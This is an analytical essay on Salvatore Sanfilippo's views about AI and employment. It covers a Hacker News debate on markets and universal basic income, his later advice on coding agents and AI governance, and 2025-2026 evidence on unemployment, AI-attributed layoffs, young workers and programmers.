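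### What share prices can show

In the essay, antirez wrote that markets "don't want to accept" a different economic system. This annoyed itsalotoffun, who replied that markets don't want anything and only express a collective opinion. Xpe thought this reading was too literal, and cropcirclbureau asked whether the collective opinion might simply be wrong.

A better challenge came from manyaoman, who said that if Sanfilippo thought the markets were mistaken, he should say how he was betting against them. But mrob answered that nobody can profit from a bet on the collapse of the whole economy. The winner might have no one to collect from and nothing to buy with the money. Investors therefore have little reason to push prices down to allow for such a collapse, even if they think it quite possible. They can, however, bet on Sanfilippo's less extreme fear of mass unemployment in an economy that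 still works.

Davidzheng asked how a market should react to a large chance of collapse combined with a large chance of enormous wealth. Suppose investors see a 30 percent chance that a share becomes worthless, a 30 percent chance that it quadruples and a 40 percent chance that it stays the same. Its expected value is 1.6 times its present price, so they may well buy it. Share prices, whose rise Sanfilippo took as a sign of complacency, can thus rise even when investors are quite afraid.

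### Paying people who have no work

Early in the debate, schneems called universal basic income (UBI) probably the most sensible answer, though not necessarily one that politicians would adopt. Aorloff raised the first objection, asking who pays the taxes when some people live on UBI.

Int_19h proposed paying everyone the same amount and taxing all their other income at a flat rate. With invented figures of $12,000 a year and 30 percent, a person with no other income gains $12,000, a person earning $40,000 breaks even, and a person earning $100,000 pays $18,000 more than they receive. The scheme balances if other income averages $40,000 per person. It still balances if machines replace workers, as long as the tax also covers the profits of whoever owns the machines. If half of all income became untaxed profits, the rate would have to double to 60 percent. The dispute over who pays is therefore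 largely about whether governments can tax those owners.

Some commenters thought that universal basic income (UBI) would discourage work, and juniperus expected the most productive people to revolt against paying for it. But essnine expected more people to start businesses, since they could still pay the rent if they failed. Discouraging work matters less if AI is doing the work. For this reason, ben_w considered UBI unsustainable until automation was very advanced, and noted that governments raising the pension age did not seem to expect that soon.

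Joeri feared that UBI would keep people alive but leave them without any route to a proper job. This differs from the usual poverty trap, in which people lose benefits when they start to earn. UBI avoids that trap, which was mcny's main reason for supporting it. Joeri expected a hard crash without UBI, after which people would work out what they could still usefully do. UBI would make the change less painful, but society might never finish adjusting. Immibis replied that this was still better than letting people die. Joeri's argument also depends on there being useful work for people to discover, which btilly doubted.

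Leshow objected to UBI from the left, arguing that people would still have to buy everything they need, so the payment would subsidize the companies they buy from. Leshow wanted the state to provide housing, healthcare and education to everyone instead. Ben_w, who is a landlord, partly agreed, and expected rents to rise by the full amount of any UBI. That is probably too pessimistic, because a UBI paid for by taxes takes spending power from some tenants and gives it to others. But rents for the cheapest homes could still rise, unless somebody built more of them.

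Sneak estimated that leshow's plan would cost $3 trillion to $5 trillion a year in the United States. Mcny replied that Americans already spend about that much on healthcare. Much of the cost would replace rent, fees and insurance that people now pay themselves, though different people would be paying. Jostylr's objection was harder to answer. People want different homes and different schools, and a company that gets this wrong can go bankrupt, whereas a government department usually carries on. Jostylr also asked whether Americans really wanted their current leaders to control everyone's housing, healthcare and education. Politicians would have far fewer of these decisions to make under UBI.

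Sanfilippo also worried about leadership. Replying to btilly, he wrote that society could handle mostly automated work well if its leaders were clever, made the right decisions and could resist large companies. He feared that this change might come under "the current weak leadership". He did not say what the right decisions were. When another commenter asked why anyone should trust a database developer on economics more than they would a taxi driver, Sanfilippo answered that people didn't have to trust him, but they did have to argue with him so that they could judge politicians better when voting.

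Some commenters doubted that voting would be enough. Atleastoptimal argued that governments and employers treat people tolerably because they need people's work, and that this protection would disappear if AI replaced workers. Omnimus disagreed and thought that a third of the workforce with nothing to do would have plenty of time to organize. Without jobs, though, they could vote but not threaten to strike.

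## What Sanfilippo proposed later, and what happened to jobs

"AI is different" contains no advice on what to do. Sanfilippo first called for preparation five months later, after he had changed how he worked. In December 2025 he still used AI models only through a chat page in his browser. He wrote then that the main challenge in AI over the next 20 years was avoiding extinction, and did not mention jobs. By January he was giving whole tasks to a coding agent, which he had advised against the previous summer.

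### What he asked for

In "Don't fall into the anti-AI hype", posted in January 2026, Sanfilippo admitted that he had expected it to take at least a few more years for AI to completely reshape programming. He now thought that for most projects, writing the code yourself was "no longer sensible, if not to have fun". He described four jobs he had just done with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In one, Claude Code took five minutes to write a 700-line C library that runs a small language model and is only 15 percent slower than PyTorch, the standard software. In another, he gave it the design document for changes he had made to part of Redis over the previous weeks, and it reproduced his work in about 20 minutes.

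The second example is impressive but slightly misleading about time. Sanfilippo had already worked out the design, which is often the slow part, so the 20 minutes covered only the rest of the job. He did say that the models needed good hints about the result.

Sanfilippo was worried about "the folks that will get fired", but did not know whether companies would keep their programmers and build more, or keep fewer and save on salaries. He feared that people in some other fields would become completely replaceable. He proposed voting for governments that understand what is happening and will support people left without work. He expected the pressure for such governments to grow as more people were fired.

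The proposal is short on detail. Sanfilippo didn't say how much support people should get, for how long or who would pay, although he had already written a novel about universal basic income. The political mechanism also works only after the damage is done, and it works best if the job losses are visible. They are harder to notice when a company stops hiring 23-year-olds without firing anyone.

He was also "scared about the centralization" of AI, though he thought open-weight models, especially Chinese ones, were limiting it for now. In August 2025 he had doubted that a few companies could remain the only sellers of intelligence, but by January he no longer assumed they couldn't.

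The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who recommended the post on 11 January, reported heated discussions of it on Hacker News and on Lobsters, a smaller, similar site. Many of the objections on Hacker News were about what programming is. Sanfilippo had told programmers that the fun was in building things and was still "untouched". Some readers replied that they enjoyed writing the code itself, and that waiting for a model and checking its output was miserable.

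A more serious objection was that some programmers discover their design is wrong by writing the code, so they can't simply supply the ideas and leave the rest to a machine. An engineer who builds life-sustaining equipment said such projects take as long as people need to understand them, and faster typing doesn't shorten that. Another reader argued that a junior programmer who is closely supervised becomes a senior one, whereas a model needs the same supervision next year. Better models may well need less, but the point about juniors matters for employment, since a company that stops training them will eventually have to find senior programmers elsewhere.

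Sanfilippo had also written that a stock market crash would be irrelevant in the long run. When a critic raised this, he replied that the technology had value independent of the market and might "reshape the economy entirely". That is a fair point about the technology, but it would be little comfort to people who lost their jobs in a crash.

By July 2026 Sanfilippo was telling programmers to control the ideas in their software and mostly stop reading the code. He said he kept writing about this to soften the change for people less prepared than he was, many of them younger. He was unsure what young people should learn, but thought they should still write programs, perhaps a small database or an interpreter, and doubted they would gain much from checking a model's output. This is sensible advice about learning, but practice projects are unpaid, while checking and small repairs are part of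 what companies used to pay beginners to do.

Later that month he turned from work to AI safety in a reply to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Sanfilippo argued that open-weight models were the least serious of AI's risks, because the first serious accident would probably happen inside a leading company while it was testing a new model, and because one person with access could leak a closed model. He therefore did not want any company to decide alone whether its own model was safe enough. He called for a joint safety organization with experts from around the world, recognized by the governments of the countries where the leading companies are based.

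He also argued, more broadly, that a few chief executives were making hard choices for humanity "just because they have GPUs and money", without the background or the legitimacy to do so. The argument is strong, but the organization he proposed would only partly solve the problem. Nobody elects experts either, and most countries have no leading AI company, so he did not ask for recognition from their governments. The organization would also not deal with jobs, for which his proposal remained the one he had made in January.

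### Unemployment and announced layoffs

The unemployment rate is the simplest place to look for signs that AI has already displaced workers on a large scale. In the United States, it was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Company payrolls fell by 6,000 jobs that month, after average gains of 67,000 a month over the previous year.

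The unemployment rate fell over the year because a million fewer people were working or looking for work. The number of unemployed people dropped by about 900,000, and the number of people in work dropped by about 120,000. Some of the decline might reflect displaced workers who had given up, but only 328,000 people said in the survey that they had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them, and that number had just fallen sharply.

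Immigration probably explains more of the slow growth. With net immigration near zero, even the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month was enough by most estimates to keep unemployment from rising, the economist Dean Baker told Xinhua (*U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026). So displacement did not put large numbers of people out of work. The unemployment rate can't show whether people lost good jobs and took worse ones, because anyone who works one hour for pay in the survey week counts as employed.

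Layoff announcements look more alarming. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, put the total for the first eleven months of 2026 at 692,510. According to the Chinese news report *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), employers blamed AI for 142,393 of these cuts, 160 percent more than a year earlier. That implies about 55,000 for 2025.

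| Announced cuts, January to November | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed to AI | about 55,000 | 142,393 |
| Other reasons | about 1,116,000 | 550,117 |
| Total | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |

AI's share of job cuts rose from about 5 percent to 21 percent, partly because cuts for other reasons halved. More than half of the overall fall in cuts came from government, which had announced enormous cuts in 2025. The 142,393 cuts over eleven months amount to fewer than one for every thousand working Americans.

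The monthly numbers vary widely. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 job cuts in November, more than 16 times as many as in October. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm thought the important change was in which companies were citing AI. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes him as saying, "These are consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies." Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

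The count covers plans and relies on the reasons employers give, so it can't show whether AI was often just an excuse, as sceptics on Hacker News suspected. But it could also be too low, because an employer that leaves vacancies unfilled has nothing to announce.

### Young workers

The best-known evidence of displacement is a study of payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll software company, released in August 2025 by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. They ranked occupations by "exposure", roughly the share of their tasks that an LLM could affect, and tracked employment in each by age. By that November, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, after accounting for how well each firm was doing. Employment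 of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* updated the study in August 2026 with data to June. It reported that employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed ones. The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier by the same measure.

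The 19 percent is the gap between two groups of young workers, not the share of jobs lost. Since November 2022, employment of young people had fallen by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the others. For every 100 young workers in each group at the start, there were now 89 in the more exposed occupations and 110 in the others, and 89 is 19 percent less than 110. So nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and some of the young people missing from the exposed ones may be working there instead.

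Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more. Employment fell mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they use it to help with their own work. That pattern fits AI better than a general slowdown. It also resembles a finding by Autor and his co-authors, whose research on new job titles linked inventions that add to what workers can do with new work.

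Iscenko and Curto Millet, two economists at Google, which sells AI, proposed a different cause, rising interest rates. In *Looking for the Ladder*, they examined 238 million job postings and found that postings for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. The Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest rate rises in forty years that March, and many of the exposed occupations are in finance, information and professional services, which are sensitive to rates.

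They also explained why a general hiring freeze would look as if it targeted the young. Imagine an occupation with the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, where nobody is hired or dismissed for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Every older group stays the same size, because it gains as many workers from the group below as it loses. This explains very well why the damage appears among the young, but not why hiring fell in the first place.

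*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) supported the interest-rate explanation with different data. They used monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate how likely workers in each group of occupations were to claim benefits. The risk in AI-exposed occupations began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. Once they accounted for these occupations' greater sensitivity to interest rates, the period after ChatGPT's release was associated with almost no additional risk.

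They also studied more than ten million LinkedIn profiles, because new graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim benefits. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed occupations at lower rates than earlier graduates, and this gap also opened before ChatGPT. But the job-start records end in December 2024, before coding agents became good enough to change Sanfilippo's mind.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors had replied to the argument about interest rates in February 2026 and added to their reply in August. The gap remained when they controlled for exposure to rate rises and when they left out technology firms, and it was still widening in mid-2026, well after rates had peaked. Interest rates therefore convincingly explain how the trouble began, but are a weaker explanation of why it kept getting worse for the young. But the researchers call their results descriptive and do not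 claim to know how much of the gap AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it was opening before generative AI was in wide use, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

One of those surveys gives a calmer picture of 2026. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August with the same months of the previous four years. New graduates look for work in summer, and Fairlie and Wu thought this might be the first summer when enough employers used AI for an effect to show. Unemployment did not spike, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees, even when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking.

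The lack of a spike in graduate unemployment weighs against the idea that AI had shut new graduates out of work altogether. But a household survey includes few recent graduates in any month, so it could miss a modest rise. It also counts a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but is waiting tables as employed. The number of young people in exposed occupations can therefore fall without a spike in graduate unemployment.

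Evidence from France is similar. In *Generative AI*, published in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported that permanent hires of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI than in others, while firms that used AI intensively employed about as many people overall as other firms. But interest rates rose in Europe too, so the French evidence does not rule them out as a cause.

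The most encouraging result comes from a study of 21,000 American firms by the financial firm Ramp and the research company Revelio Labs, which NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes. The firms that invested most in AI increased their entry-level staff by 12 percent in the two years after adopting it. The economist Anders Humlum took this as evidence that heavy users of AI hire more than anyone else. They do, but AI may not be the reason, since growing firms have more money for both software and staff. A firm that grows by taking customers from its rivals may also be causing job losses at those rivals.

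### Programmers

Programming, Sanfilippo's own profession, ought to show the effects of AI early. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the public work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with records of their AI use. They compared the later work of developers who adopted a tool with that of similar developers who had not. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved changes to the code) by 40 percent. The cumulative rise was 140 percent with interactive agents and 180 percent with autonomous agents.

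Much less of this reached users. The developers started 50 percent more projects but made only 30 percent more releases, according to MIT Sloan's account of the paper. The economists attribute the gap to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it. In a made-up example, a release takes 100 hours, 36 of them spent writing code. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast, those 36 hours become 13 and the release takes 77, which allows 30 percent more releases in the same time. The engineer of life-sustaining equipment had told Sanfilippo more or less the same thing.

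So far, AI has left programmers with a lot to do. That may change, because Sanfilippo's July advice is aimed at this remaining work. He was still checking all the AI-written code for Redis, mainly out of respect for its users, but he expected the latest models to find far more errors than he did. If he is right and companies follow his advice, the 64 hours will shrink as well.

Demand is another limit. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces but no increase in total use. The hope on Hacker News that displaced engineers would build new products depends on people wanting them. App use shows little sign of that demand yet, though much commercial software never appears in an app store.

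Frank and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, graduates got jobs faster if their courses had covered more of the material LLMs can handle. This is encouraging for students, though the result is not specific to computing. It is also only a rough guide for someone starting a degree now, because those graduates chose their courses years earlier.

### The optimistic and the alarmed

David George of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz called an AI job apocalypse a "complete fantasy" in May 2026, as Lichtenberg recounts in *The AI job apocalypse is 'unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history'* (2026). He accused people who fear one of the "lump-of-labour fallacy", the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. When spreadsheets arrived, he wrote, the United States lost about a million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. His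 firm has billions invested in AI, but the employment figures so far mostly support him. Even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he expected AI to displace more workers by now, according to Fairlie and Wu.

George's argument is weaker when applied to the future. On Hacker News, btilly worried that AI, unlike a spreadsheet, could become a financial analyst. The economist Anton Korinek likewise told The New York Times that if companies succeed in building AI as general as human intelligence, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy".

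Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, also used the spreadsheet to argue that cheaper analysis creates work. His own research complicated that argument two months later. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025 using records of what people ask Claude to do. They found no detectable effect on employment, but a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the occupations that used AI most. If AI caused the decline, people are keeping their jobs but their real wages are growing more slowly, a mild version of the ceiling that ben_w described on Hacker News.

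There are reasons to doubt that it did. The decline was steepest among the lowest-paid and was not significant among top earners, which would be odd if AI were the cause, since it is used so much in well-paid office work. Low-paid workers had also received unusually large pay rises during the labour shortages after the pandemic, so some slowing was likely anyway. The Stanford payroll study found changes in employment rather than in base pay.

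Other economists are less sure of either outcome. Lichtenberg places Acemoglu among the "patient", who expect companies to take decades to absorb AI, partly because it is unreliable and partly because organizations are hard to change. The Remote Labor Index has jumped since then, which weakens the first reason more than the second. Autor thinks AI could help rebuild middle-class work if people use it well, but says he is arguing that this is possible, not forecasting it.

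Lichtenberg also points out that preparing for mass displacement that never comes would do less harm than wrongly trusting the optimists. Governments would spend money on support that few people need in the first case, but in the second, millions of people would depend on a safety net that wasn't built for them. This is a better argument for Sanfilippo's January proposal than his own, because people can accept it without believing that the jobs will disappear. However, voters would have to act before many people have been fired, when, by Sanfilippo's account, the political pressure would be weakest.
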